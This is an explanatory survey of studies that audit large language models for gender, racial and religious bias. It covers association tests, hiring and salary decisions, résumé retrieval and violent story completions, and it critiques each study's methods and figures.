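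In one answer, GPT-4 had to label 14 school subjects "boy" or "girl". It gave "girl" to five of the seven humanities and arts subjects and "boy" to five of the seven sciences, which scores 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. (The formula in the paper divides by the number of words each label received, while its worked example divides by the length of each half-list. The two agree here but can differ slightly when the model uses one label more often.)

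For each association, the researchers also wrote a decision. The model first invents short profiles of two people and then assigns each of them to one of two options:

- **Gender:** Julia and Ben, a married couple, are running two workshops, one on a topic such as weddings and the other on one such as management. Who should lead which?
- **Race:** two applicants at a career fair are considering two jobs, such as secretary and executive. Who should apply for which?
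- **Religion:** a Christian and a follower of another religion each invite the user to something. Whom should the user join for a religious service, and whom for a party?

The decision score is the share of answers that follow the stereotype, so 0.5 is neutral. Bai and colleagues tested eight models: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, two versions of Claude 3, three of Llama 2, and Alpaca-7B, a small model based on Llama. They covered 21 stereotypes and varied the wording to produce 33,600 different prompts. The journal version, *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), reports statistically significant bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes on each test.

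These are the averages across the eight models in the preprint's main run:

| Stereotype | Association (neutral = 0) | Decision (neutral = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" with bad and good words | 0.705 | 0.635 |
| Black and white family names with bad and good words; lower- and higher-status jobs | −0.027 | 0.722 |
| Women with family, men with careers | 0.357 | 0.744 |
| Women with humanities, men with science | 0.304 | 0.667 |
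| Women with supporting roles, men with power | 0.263 | 0.628 |
| Islam compared with Christianity | 0.203 | 0.605 |
| Judaism compared with Christianity | 0.127 | 0.629 |
| Buddhism compared with Christianity | 0.050 | 0.547 |

### How much the race and religion results mean

The strongest racial association depends on the words "black" and "white". English writers also use "black" and "dark" for grim moods and bad news, so a model could link them with "tragic" for reasons unrelated to race. When the researchers used family names instead, the average association was about zero, and it was at or slightly below zero in all three variations. But the names were poor cues. Johnson was meant to suggest a Black person and Miller a white one, yet many white Americans are called Johnson. Words about guilt, where the average association was 0.49, are a better test because "black" has few other meanings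 next to "convict" or "acquitted".

The hiring decisions look more serious. In the main run, GPT-4 gave the lower-status job to the Black applicant 84% of the time. However, those prompts indicated race by accent, comparing a person with a strong African accent to one with a strong English accent. A strong foreign accent may also suggest that someone is a recent immigrant or less fluent in English, which could affect their suitability for some of the jobs. An earlier pilot used names such as Lakisha Jones and Brad Murphy instead, and the figure was 74%, so accent is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

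A more basic problem is that the applicants were not equally qualified, because the model wrote both profiles before deciding and could give one person better qualifications for the better job. In one answer, GPT-4 invented two backgrounds, then recommended a candidate called Barnes for an executive post because of his leadership skills and one called Chang for a secretarial post because of her administrative expertise. Such answers show stereotyping that would matter if someone asked a model to make up characters or draft biographies, but this isn't the same as treating identical applicants differently.

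Bai and colleagues describe a small pro-Christian bias in the religion scenarios. In about 60% of the decisions, the models sent the user to the religious occasion with the Muslim and to the social one with the Christian. The figure for Jewish people was 63%. For Buddhists it was 55%, not significantly different from 50%. The result for Muslims held in all three variations, at 61 to 67%, but the result for Jewish people fell to 47% when the researchers replaced the key words with synonyms. No job or loan is at stake in these scenarios, so the finding is better described as a tendency to associate Muslims mainly with their religion than as a preference for Christian applicants.

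### Were the decisions less biased than the associations?

Bai and colleagues report that decision bias was weaker than association bias, partly because the decisions varied more. Their test statistics, 36 for decisions and 76 for associations, support this. But each decision is either stereotyped or not, while an association score averages over a list of words, so decisions give noisier results even when the average tendency is the same.

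On average across all models and stereotypes in the main run, models assigned about 62% of the words to the stereotypical label (an association score of 0.243) and made the stereotypical decision 65% of the time. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus stereotyped less in their decisions than in their word lists, but the smallest Llama model had almost no bias in its associations and a clear bias in its decisions. Models also refused about 20% of the decision prompts and none of the word lists, so the decision scores cover only the prompts they answered.

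To test whether associations predict decisions, the researchers gave GPT-4 both tasks in one prompt. For each one-point rise in the association score, the odds of a stereotyped decision rose by a factor of 2.68. In the fitted model, the predicted probability rises from 61% at an association score of 0 to 81% at a score of 1. This difference is sizeable, but GPT-4 had just written out the word pairs when it made the decision, and those words may have influenced it. The association score also explained only a small part of the variation. A strong word association is therefore a reason to test a model's decisions, but the test is still worthwhile when the association is weak.

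### Later runs of the association test

Bai and colleagues repeated the association test on GPT-4o when OpenAI released it in May 2024, and found very little improvement. They also told GPT-4 to treat people from all groups equally, which lowered its average association from 0.40 to 0.24. This effect was smaller than the one Tamkin and colleagues got by telling Claude 2 to ignore demographic details, perhaps because a word-labelling task has no neutral answer for the model to choose.

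Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, ran the test on newer models to see whether reasoning before answering affected bias. They used only 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias in the original study, so their averages should be higher than the original study's even if the level of bias had not changed.

| Model | Association without reasoning | With reasoning |
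|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The comparison is cleanest for Claude and Gemini, where Apsel and Jones switched reasoning on or off in the same model. For OpenAI they compared two different models, and for Llama they only asked the model to think step by step. Reasoning had the largest effect on the pairing of race with guilt. It had almost no effect on skin tone, which they attribute to the ordinary meanings of "dark" and "light". They did not rerun the decision scenarios, so their results don't establish whether the newer models still assign people to stereotyped roles. All of these models now have successors.

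Post-training may even strengthen some associations. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) argues that post-training reduces a model's awareness of race, so the model fails to detect when an ambiguous word such as "black" refers to people.

### Why the two designs disagree

Tamkin and colleagues asked about one person at a time, and a "yes" always benefited that person, so a model could approve everyone. In Bai and colleagues' decisions, the model had to give one of two people the less attractive role.

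Bai and colleagues tested this difference directly by asking GPT-4 about one person and one option, with a yes-or-no answer. The bias shrank. GPT-4 said yes to women studying science 91% of the time and to women studying humanities 100% of the time. Across all the stereotypes, they scored its answers on a scale where 1 means always yes:

| | Favourable option | Unfavourable option |
|---|---|---|
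| Person from a marginalised group | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Person from another group | 0.93 | 0.59 |

The left-hand column shows that GPT-4 approved good outcomes slightly more often for marginalised groups, which agrees with Tamkin and colleagues. The right-hand column shows that it also gave these groups bad outcomes more often, by a much larger margin. An audit limited to decisions about loans, jobs and transplants would find only the small advantage.

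Asking a model to choose between two people does not by itself produce stereotyped decisions, though. When Bone and colleagues had models choose between applicants for the same job and controlled for qualifications, the models favoured women and Black people on average. The stereotyped results in Bai and colleagues' study probably come more from the unequal roles and invented profiles than from the comparison itself. Rating and ranking can still give different results, for reasons beyond these two studies.

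*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) found a similar contrast using another indirect test. GPT-4o showed significant bias in one of 12 situations when the researchers asked it directly, but when it played characters from different groups, the characters acted differently in 11 of the 12. The role-play test measures how a model portrays people, which is closer to inventing profiles than to judging applicants.

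### What short cases add and what they lose

Auditors can use generated cases to study decisions for which they could never collect enough real files, and to do so before anyone deploys a model to make them. They can also keep the same attributes and scoring across very different decisions, which helps show whether a preference is specific to hiring. For instance, an age effect that appears in decisions about transplants, loans and job offers is hard to explain by what employers look for.

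Written scenarios are less realistic than actual decisions. A real file might run to several pages, but a scenario is only a paragraph long, so the phrase "a 20-year-old white female" is hard to overlook and may look like the point of the question. The facts also tend to favour approval, as GPT-4's approval rate of about 90% suggests, whereas an employer with many applicants has to reject most of them. There is also no human baseline like the one from the field experiments, because nobody has sent these cases to hospitals or banks.

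The number of prompts can also make the results look more precise than they are. GenderBench lists its small number of questions as a limitation, which also applies to the original study. That study's 9,450 explicit prompts are versions of only 70 cases, all written by a language model. Adding more ages and names would make the estimates for those cases more precise, but testing whether the effects hold elsewhere would require new cases, preferably written by people who make such decisions.

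## Rankings, letters, advice and salary estimates

An employer can also ask a model to write to applicants, search résumés for the best matches, or suggest what to pay someone. Auditors have to turn these letters, rankings and advice into numbers before they can compare groups. The choice of output matters because some models select women more often but suggest lower pay for them.

### Acceptance and rejection emails

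An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, asked five models to write an email telling a named applicant the outcome of a job application. The request did not mention the outcome, so the model had to choose one. (This is a different team from the one that had GPT-3.5 score 361,000 invented résumés.)

The researchers used 300 first names, 50 for each combination of two genders and three groups (White, Black and Hispanic). The 820 templates included no résumés and combined 41 job settings, four statements about the applicant's qualifications and five wordings of the request. The models wrote more than 2 million emails, so the researchers labelled 1,200 by hand and trained a simple classifier to sort the rest into acceptances and rejections. They hid the names from the classifier so that it could not add its own bias. On a sample of 170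 emails, its F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, was 0.98 out of 1.

The researchers conclude that models often favour White applicants over Hispanic ones. Their own figures support this for only two of the five models. The table gives acceptance rates for the seven job settings that all five models received, averaged over male and female names:

| Model | White names | Black names | Hispanic names |
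|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 53.8% | 54.6% | 53.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 49.7% | 50.5% | 48.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 34.9% | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 26.6% | 27.6% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.2% | 25.8% | 26.3% |

Llama 2 7B favoured White over Hispanic names by 0.8 points and Llama 2 13B by 2.8. In the other three models, the two groups were within 0.2 points of each other. These figures pool men and women, which hides a gap in GPT-3.5. It accepted Hispanic men least often of the six groups (24.5%) and Hispanic women most often (28.2%).

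The template could change the direction of the gap. When the request did not mention qualifications, Mistral 7B accepted 77.3% of White women and 76.5% of White men. When it described the applicant as somewhat qualified, the model accepted 42.9% of White women and 52.8% of White men. The model accepted nearly all applicants described as highly qualified and almost none described as unqualified, with gaps of less than a percentage point in both cases. A name can affect the outcome most when the decision is close, so an audit that used only strong and weak applicants would have missed the 10-point gap in favour of White men.

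### Which résumés a search returns

Some recruiting software searches for suitable résumés without asking a model to write anything. It can use an embedding model, which converts a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness between two lists *a* and *b* is their cosine similarity,

(*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and lower as they diverge. The software compares each résumé with the job description and returns the closest ones.

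In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models built on Mistral 7B, using 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They gave each résumé one of 120 first names and the surname Williams, which is about equally likely to belong to a Black or a White American. They then checked whether each race and gender group appeared equally often among the résumés closest to a job description.

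The models significantly favoured White names in 85.1% of tests and women's names in 11.1%, which correspond to 23 and 3 of the 27 tests (three models across nine occupations). These percentages show only how often a gap was significant, not its size, so they are not comparable with the percentage-point gaps from other audits. Black men did worst, and in some comparisons the models favoured the other group in every test. Wilson and Caliskan (2025) highlight this result in their summary for the Brookings Institution, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*.

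The racial result depends partly on the choice of names. For one set, the researchers chose White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names, to reflect the sizes of the two populations. Wilson and Caliskan report that matching the frequencies differently can change which race the models favour in most tests. Some of the apparent preference for White names may therefore be a preference for common names. Shortening the résumés, which makes the name a larger part of the text, also raised the number of biased outcomes by 22.2%.

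An embedding model ranks résumés without producing a chain of thought that auditors could search for the cue, so they can only compare which résumés it returns.

### Advice in dollars and probabilities

Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025), in *What's in a Name?*, asked GPT-4 for advice about a named person and told it to reply with only a number. The number was an opening offer for something the person was selling, the person's chance of winning an election or a chess match, a sports ranking, or a starting salary. The researchers used 42 prompts, covering 14 situations at three levels of detail each. They ran every prompt 100 times with each of 40 names, for 168,000 answers.

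When the prompt gave no details about a bicycle, GPT-4 suggested offering an average of $226 to a seller with a White man's name and $61 to one with a Black woman's name. When the prompt described the bicycle and gave its market value of $500, the averages were $396 and $393. In most situations, the advice disadvantaged Black people and women, and Black women the most. Five other models gave broadly similar results.

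Including a relevant number in the prompt removed most of the gaps but created one in the election estimates. GPT-4 gave Black and White candidates for Chicago's city council the same 43% chance of winning, with or without a description of their experience. When the prompt added that the candidate had raised $300,000, the estimates became 45% for Black candidates and 52% for White ones. Unlike a bicycle's market value, which nearly determines what to offer, a fundraising total still leaves the model to judge how strong the candidate is.

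The salary offers are the most relevant to hiring. The table shows which gender GPT-4 offered more, and by how much:

| Job | Name only | With years of experience | With experience and previous salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security guard | men, $256 | men, $251 | women, $198 |
| Software developer | men, $1,035 | men, $895 | women, $76 |
| Lawyer | men, $3,638 | men, $5,235 | women, $605 |

The largest gap, for lawyers with stated experience, was 8% of the average offer to women. When GPT-4's prompt included the previous salary, the gaps reversed direction for all three jobs, though they were small. Black applicants received the higher average offer in seven of the nine comparisons, the opposite of the study's overall finding on race. Several of those differences were tiny, but they are enough reason not to apply a conclusion drawn from scenarios about bicycles and elections to salaries.

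### Hired more often, offered less

Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024), in *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B on both candidate selection and pay. For selection, they listed eight names, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups, and asked the model to pick the best candidate for a job. The prompt said that the candidates had similar education and experience. They repeated this 400 times for each of 40 jobs, so a model with no preference would pick each group about 50 times per job. GPT-3.5 picked White women most often for 28 jobs, and Llama 3 did so for 26. These counts may make a slight preference look strong, because the model had to pick someone and could tell the candidates apart only by name.

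To test salary offers, the researchers gave each model one applicant at a time, with a short biography stripped of signs of gender. GPT-3.5 offered White women less than White men in 19 of 28 jobs and more in none. Llama 3 offered them less in 16 jobs and more in three. Where men's and women's offers differed significantly, the average gap was 0.7% for GPT-3.5 and 1.2% for Llama 3.

The results for Black men were nearly the opposite. GPT-3.5 picked them most often for only one job, yet offered them higher pay than White men in 16 jobs and lower pay in one. It would therefore have appeared to disadvantage Black men in an audit that measured only selection and to favour them in one that measured only pay.

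In the 16 occupations for which the researchers had data, the median earnings of American men and women differed by 13% on average, while the models' average salary offers differed by about 1% at most. So the models were not simply repeating real pay statistics.

Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, found the same combination for gender. They gave seven models 120 real résumés and asked in separate requests how qualified the applicant was, whether to hire them and what to pay. Averaged across the models, women were 14% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé. All the models except GPT-4 and Gemini recommended lower average pay for women, although the overall gap was under 3 cents on the dollar. The study grew out of a 2024 thesis, and the models date from 2023 and early 2024.

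The evidence is weaker for individual models. With male and female first names and no added instructions, gender significantly affected hiring in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B, and pay in Llama 2 7B and 70B, but no model showed both effects. In a second experiment, which used neutral names followed by pronouns, gender significantly affected both hiring and pay in Llama 2 13B and 70B. However, one of the two results for each model only narrowly passed the 0.05 threshold, and Gerszberg and colleagues ran many such tests.

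They also tried adding a one-sentence instruction to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion and to evaluate everyone fairly. This made the gender difference in hiring much larger in GPT-3.5 and all three Llama 2 models. It did not reliably close the pay gap. A similar instruction had worked well on Claude 2 in Tamkin and colleagues' written cases, so a fairness instruction needs testing on each model and output.

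Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that models may overcompensate when a question seems likely to expose bias, while Nghiem and colleagues suspect post-training. Either could explain why women do well in hiring decisions and less well in pay, but neither team tested its explanation.

### Twelve versions of each résumé

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of salary estimates, *Before a Human Reads the Name*. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for a man and one for a woman in each of six groups: Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic, Native American and White. Work history, education and skills were identical in all twelve. Names, pronouns and honorifics such as "Mr." and "Mrs." indicated gender. The male versions also used stereotypically masculine descriptions such as "decisive" and "technical lead", and the female versions used stereotypically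 feminine ones such as "empathetic" and "people manager". A closing sentence about memberships and languages helped to indicate race or ethnicity.

The study gave every résumé version to five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, a large DeepSeek model, and small models from the Llama and Mistral families. None was among the strongest available when the study appeared. Each model played two roles, an ordinary recruiter with no training in avoiding bias and a senior expert with fairness training. In separate requests, it estimated a salary, listed ten suitable jobs and wrote a short recommendation. The researchers used the midpoint when a model gave a salary range and excluded unclear answers. For each résumé, they then subtracted the female version's salary estimate from the male version's.

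The average estimate was higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role. The gap ranged from 0.98% of the women's average ($756), for GPT-4o-mini as the senior expert, to 2.82% ($2,715), for Llama in the same role. Men also had the higher average in each of the six racial and ethnic groups. Keita and colleagues repeated the analysis in 48 ways, for example by excluding very high salaries, and the direction of the gap never changed.

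Keita and colleagues also told the models to base the estimate only on the name, while still supplying the whole résumé. This widened the gap in eight of the ten combinations. For DeepSeek as a recruiter, the gap rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. The instruction may have encouraged the models to rely on gender, so they treat it as a stress test rather than a typical use.

Telling models to play a fairness-trained expert did not reliably reduce the gender gap in their salary estimates. Across five models and three versions of the salary instruction, the gap was significantly smaller with the expert role in seven cases and larger in two. The role had more effect on the overall level of the estimates, raising Llama's by 7.2% and lowering Mistral's by 9.4%.

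Differences between racial groups varied much more from model to model. They are also hard to interpret, because the models often failed to recognise the intended group. When the researchers asked four models to identify the group from the full profile, the models were right at least 98.5% of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 48% of the time for Native American versions and 8% for White versions.

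### Separating the name from the description

The salary gap might come from the applicants' descriptions rather than their names, because a "technical lead" may earn more than a "people manager" regardless of gender.

To test this, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the résumés and combined both kinds of name line with both kinds of description. The name line contains the name, honorific and pronouns. For both White and Black applicants, there were four versions:

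- a woman's name line with feminine descriptions
- a woman's name line with masculine descriptions
- a man's name line with feminine descriptions
- a man's name line with masculine descriptions

Comparing men's and women's name lines with the same descriptions shows the effect of the name line, and comparing the two kinds of description under the same name line shows the effect of the descriptions. The two effects add up to the full gap between the original male and female versions. For Mistral as a recruiter, for example, the full gap was 3.67%, with 1.19% from the name line and 2.48% from the descriptions.

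The table gives each effect as a percentage of the average estimate for the original female versions. GPT-3.5 is missing because OpenAI had retired it. An asterisk marks effects that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Model and role | Name line: higher for | Increase from masculine descriptions | Full gap in favour of men |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, recruiter | women, 0.41 | 1.03* | 0.62* |
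| DeepSeek, recruiter | men, 1.47* | 1.03* | 2.50* |
| Llama, recruiter | men, 1.33* | 2.34* | 3.67* |
| Mistral, recruiter | men, 1.19* | 2.48* | 3.67* |
| GPT-4o-mini, expert | women, 0.19 | 1.49* | 1.29* |
| DeepSeek, expert | men, 0.45 | 1.51* | 1.96* |
| Llama, expert | men, 1.99* | 1.68* | 3.67* |
| Mistral, expert | men, 0.47 | 2.85* | 3.32* |

Masculine descriptions raised the estimate in all eight cases, but a man's name line raised it significantly in only four. The range of 0.98% to 2.82% from the main experiment therefore overstates how much the models responded to gender alone. For GPT-4o-mini, the descriptions account for the whole gap. The evidence that a man's name, honorific and pronouns raise the estimate is strongest for DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral as recruiters, and for Llama as the expert.

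The result also indicates how much automatic rewriting can affect a model's estimates if it changes more than the cue. Changes to a few words with no apparent connection to gender moved salary estimates by 1 to 3%, as much as the name line did.

The job lists and recommendations gave less evidence of bias. Keita and colleagues measured the overlap between two lists as the number of shared titles divided by the number of distinct titles across both lists. For the top five jobs, the average overlap between a man's list and a woman's was only 0.13 to 0.37, depending on the model and role. Random variation between answers could explain this low overlap. In a small check with GPT-4o-mini and eight résumés, two answers to an identical request overlapped by 0.517, about the same as answers for a man and a woman (0.527). The first job listed was managerial slightly more often for men, by 0.5 to 2.0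 percentage points, but the male descriptions included managerial titles, which may explain the difference.

For the recommendations, the researchers measured the shares of adjectives that expressed warmth and assertiveness. The models described women as warmer and men as more assertive. Most of this difference came from the models repeating words already in the résumé. When the résumé descriptions were the same, the name line had a significant effect in only one of 16 comparisons, where the man's recommendation was less assertive.

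### Recording a bias with its output

The same model can favour women on one output and men on another. The most direct evidence comes from Nghiem and colleagues, who found this in GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, although they supplied biographies only for the salary question. Gerszberg and colleagues used the same résumés for both questions, but only two of their models showed a significant gender difference on both.

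Comparisons across studies are less certain. Gao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured women in interview decisions, while the DeepSeek model in Keita and colleagues' study estimated higher salaries for men. The two studies used different applications and may have used different versions of the model. GPT-4o-mini, which appears in both studies, favoured women for interviews and gave the male résumés higher salaries. But its salary gap came from the descriptions, so there is no good evidence that it favours men when only the name line changes.

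The résumé audits of GPT-3.5 already disagreed about which gender it favours. Nghiem and colleagues' test, in which the model chose from a list, adds another result in favour of women. A reference finding therefore has to specify the kind of answer as well as the model version, the cue and the question.

If a pipeline tests only whether a model accepts an applicant, it can't confirm or contradict a finding about salaries. To look for a salary gap, it would have to ask for a salary and replace McNemar's test, which works only for yes-or-no decisions, with a test of the average difference within pairs. The number of résumés needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 0.05 threshold is roughly

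(2.8 / *d*)²,

where *d* is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. In Keita and colleagues' main experiment, *d* ranged from 0.12 for Llama as the expert to 0.37 for DeepSeek as a recruiter. A pipeline would therefore need about 540 résumés to find the first gap and about 60 to find the second, provided that it made all twelve versions of each and kept the gendered descriptions. It would need more if it changed only the name or corrected for testing many attributes.

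## Religion: from violent completions to decisions about applicants

Research on religious bias began with the text that models write, and most of it is still about text. The best-known result is that GPT-3 often wrote violent stories about Muslims, but writing stories is a very different task from deciding on applicants. Few audits change an applicant's religion and compare the decisions, so there are far fewer results to check a discovery pipeline against for religion than for gender or race.

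### Violence in completed sentences

Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021), in *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3 complete the phrase "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times. They counted a completion as violent if it contained any of 26 words, word fragments or phrases, such as "bomb", "kill" and "opened fire". By this measure, 66 of the 100 completions were violent. When the phrase was about Christians, 13 to 15% were.

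When asked to complete the analogy "audacious is to boldness as Muslim is to", GPT-3 gave "terrorist" or a related word in 23% of its answers. The most notable stereotype for Jewish people was "money", which appeared in 5% of answers.

The violent completions became less common when Abid and colleagues began the prompt with a compliment, such as "Muslims are hard-working." The rate fell from 66% to 46% across 50 positive adjectives, and to 20% with the six most effective. "Luxurious" worked well, apparently because it turned the completions towards money, while "calm" made little difference.

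Counting keywords is a crude way to measure violence. The list includes "shot", so a story about two Muslims ordering shots of vodka, which GPT-3 wrote in one of the published examples, would count as violent. So would a story in which Muslims are attacked. These errors probably inflate the 66% figure, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of about 50 points between Muslims and Christians.

### Names and labels after retraining

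OpenAI later used human ratings to retrain GPT-3, partly to make it less toxic, and called the result InstructGPT. *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* (Hemmatian and Varshney, 2022) tested whether InstructGPT still made the association. One set of 600 prompts used the labels "Muslim", "Christian" and "Hindu". Another 480 prompts replaced the label with an invented name typical of one of the religions, such as Ayman Elamin. A third set used the names of celebrities known for something peaceful.

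They also read the violent completions instead of relying on keywords. In 27% of them, the person in the prompt was not the one who committed the violence, and in 16% it was unclear whether the act was a crime. Leaving those out gives these counts:

| Religion | Label | Common name | Celebrity name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim | 5 | 18 | 9 |
| Christian | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Hindu | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Assuming each religion had an equal share of the prompts, the rate of violent completions rose from 2.5% to about 11% for Muslims and from zero to 5% for Christians when prompts used common names instead of labels. Names made violence more likely for every religion. The gap between Muslims and Christians grew from 2.5 points to about 6, but the larger gap comes from only ten completions. Bombs and terrorism appeared only in stories about Muslims, while armed robbery was about equally common for all three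 groups.

Hemmatian and Varshney suggest that the retraining weakened the link between the word "Muslim" and violence, but not the links between Muslim names and violence. In *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023) extended the work to ChatGPT, with 1,200 label prompts and 960 name prompts. Common names led to violent completions about as often as in InstructGPT. Labels did so far more often than in InstructGPT, though still less often than in the original GPT-3, partly because the researchers now defined violence more strictly. An auditor therefore can't assume that names evoke more bias than labels in later models, as they did in InstructGPT.

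### Debates with a winner

Other studies ask a model to write a debate between members of two groups and record who wins. Demidova, Atwany and colleagues did this in English, Arabic and Russian in *John vs. Ahmed* (2024), with models that included GPT-3.5 and Gemini. Their prompt told the model that one side must win. According to Arcuschin and colleagues, women won 75 to 100% of the time, and the racial results favoured Middle Eastern, Asian and African American speakers. Christianity dominated in English and Russian, but Islam did better in Arabic. A reference finding from this study therefore needs to specify the language as well as the model.

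*With a Grain of SALT* (Arif, Khan and colleagues, 2024) used two kinds of debate. In the first, two people argue about a question with no agreed answer, such as whether schools should allow smartphones, and the model decides who won. In the second, one side defends a position that nearly everyone accepts, such as protecting animals from cruelty, and the researchers record which group the model puts on the wrong side. They reversed the order of the groups and repeated each debate.

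They also had the models write CVs, career advice and answers to everyday problems for members of each group. A second model, DeepSeek-R1, removed the signs of identity and chose the better of two texts. For every task, a group's score against another is

(wins − losses) / comparisons,

which runs from −1 to 1. With 25 topics in two orders, there are 50 open debates for each pair of groups, so a score of 0.72 corresponds to 43 wins and 7 losses.

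The 2025 revision of the study covers four small and mid-sized open models. These are the scores for Muslims, where a positive number favours them:

| Model | Open debates, against Christians | Open debates, against Jews | CVs, against Christians | CVs, against Jews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.04 | −0.72 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.12 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.04 | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.72 |
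| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.08 | −0.52 |

With all four models, Muslims beat Jews in open debates but got worse CVs. The CV comparison uses only 25 professions, so scores between about −0.4 and 0.4 could easily arise by chance. The scores comparing Muslims with Jews are outside that range, while those comparing Muslims with Christians are well inside it. With three of the models, Muslims also beat Christians in open debates. Demidova and colleagues found a different result in English, but they used other models and another prompt.

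Arif and colleagues conclude that the models consistently prefer atheists and disadvantage Christians and Hindus. The scores for individual tasks only partly support this. In open debates, atheists came out ahead in 14 of 16 comparisons, but Jews lost to every other group in all four models. In CVs, Christians scored below the other group in 15 of 16 comparisons, while Jews scored above atheists in three of the four models. In debates with a right answer, atheists were more often on the wrong side in 15 of 16 comparisons.

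The results for gender and race are closer to those of Demidova and colleagues. Women won 78 to 84% of the open debates against men. White people generally did worst among the racial groups, and in Gemma 2 2B they lost 47 of 50 open debates to African Americans. The gender gap in CVs was less consistent. One model clearly favoured women, another slightly favoured men, and a third was close to neutral.

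Like the profiles in Bai and colleagues' scenarios, the debates and CVs are made up by the model, so they are weak evidence of how it would assess real applicants. But if someone asked the model for help with an application, a worse CV could keep them from getting an interview.

Newer studies have mostly extended this work on text. *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025) uses 8,400 debate prompts in seven languages. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) finds that models don't respond equally warmly to someone converting from one religion to another and to someone converting the other way.

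### The few audits of decisions

Many audits that could have covered religion did not. Tamkin and colleagues' 70 cases varied age, race and gender, but not religion. The small pro-Christian effect that Bai and colleagues found was in decisions about invitations, not jobs or loans. Keita and colleagues included Arab applicants because field experiments had found that employers discriminate against them and against applicants from countries with large Muslim populations, and because studies of language models seldom include either group. But they used a name, a cultural society and a language to indicate that an applicant was Arab, and none of these identifies the applicant's religion.

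Audits in India have focused on caste. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on 210 résumés and found little or no bias from names associated with race, ethnicity or legally protected castes. *Invisible Filters* (2025) changed the names in Indian interview transcripts and found no significant effect of caste or region. Neither result shows whether models treat applicants differently for being Hindu, Muslim or Sikh.

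*RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of stated religion. It studies advice to Indian technology workers. A user states one fact about their identity, describes their qualifications or work, and asks what salary, pay rise or price to expect or, in some prompts, what counter-offer to make. The prompts cover 87 identities, 12 of them religious, and every prompt is written in both English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Religion accounts for 5,400 of the 39,150 prompts. The researchers gave all the prompts to nine recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7.

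For two answers *a* and *b* to prompts that differ only in identity, the gap is

|*a* − *b*| / ((*a* + *b*) / 2) × 100%.

The average gap was 20.2%, about the difference between salaries of 1,000,000 and 1,225,000 rupees. That figure also covers caste, region, gender, disability and urban or rural location, so it isn't an estimate of religious bias. It also ignores which identity received more. If a model gave Muslims more in half of the pairs and Hindus more in the other half, the gaps would not cancel out, and even random variation would raise the average. Nair and colleagues set the temperature to zero to reduce such variation. They also measured how consistently a model ranked the identities across profiles, which is a better test of whether it systematically favours any of them.

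*When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) examined advice on buying shares, a house or life insurance, with Christian, Hindu and Muslim advisers. When the client had no stated religion, the advice leaned towards the adviser's religion in 21 of 27 scenarios. This shows models assuming a client's faith, but the scenarios involved no decisions to approve or refuse anyone.

*MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) proposes a more direct test, in which a model would read the same loan application or CV with the person described as Muslim, Christian, Jewish, Hindu or secular. The evidence would be balanced enough to justify either outcome. The design is useful, but the large gaps against Muslims given in the abstract are not findings, because Mohammad and Sheikh describe their numbers as placeholders and their charts as illustrative until they have replicated the experiments. Audits of university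 admissions that vary religion are even harder to find, as are separate figures for Sikh applicants.

### Why religion is hard to signal

An auditor can't change the apparent religion of a name without changing other things, because a name "rarely points to one clean attribute" (*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, 2026). If an employer's model rejected an applicant called Ayman Elamin, it might be reacting to Islam, to Arab ethnicity, or to the possibility that he needs a visa. Many Arabs are Christian and most Muslims are not Arab, but models may not distinguish religion from ethnicity. When the models in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) invented people, they tended to associate being Jewish with being White and being Buddhist with being Asian.

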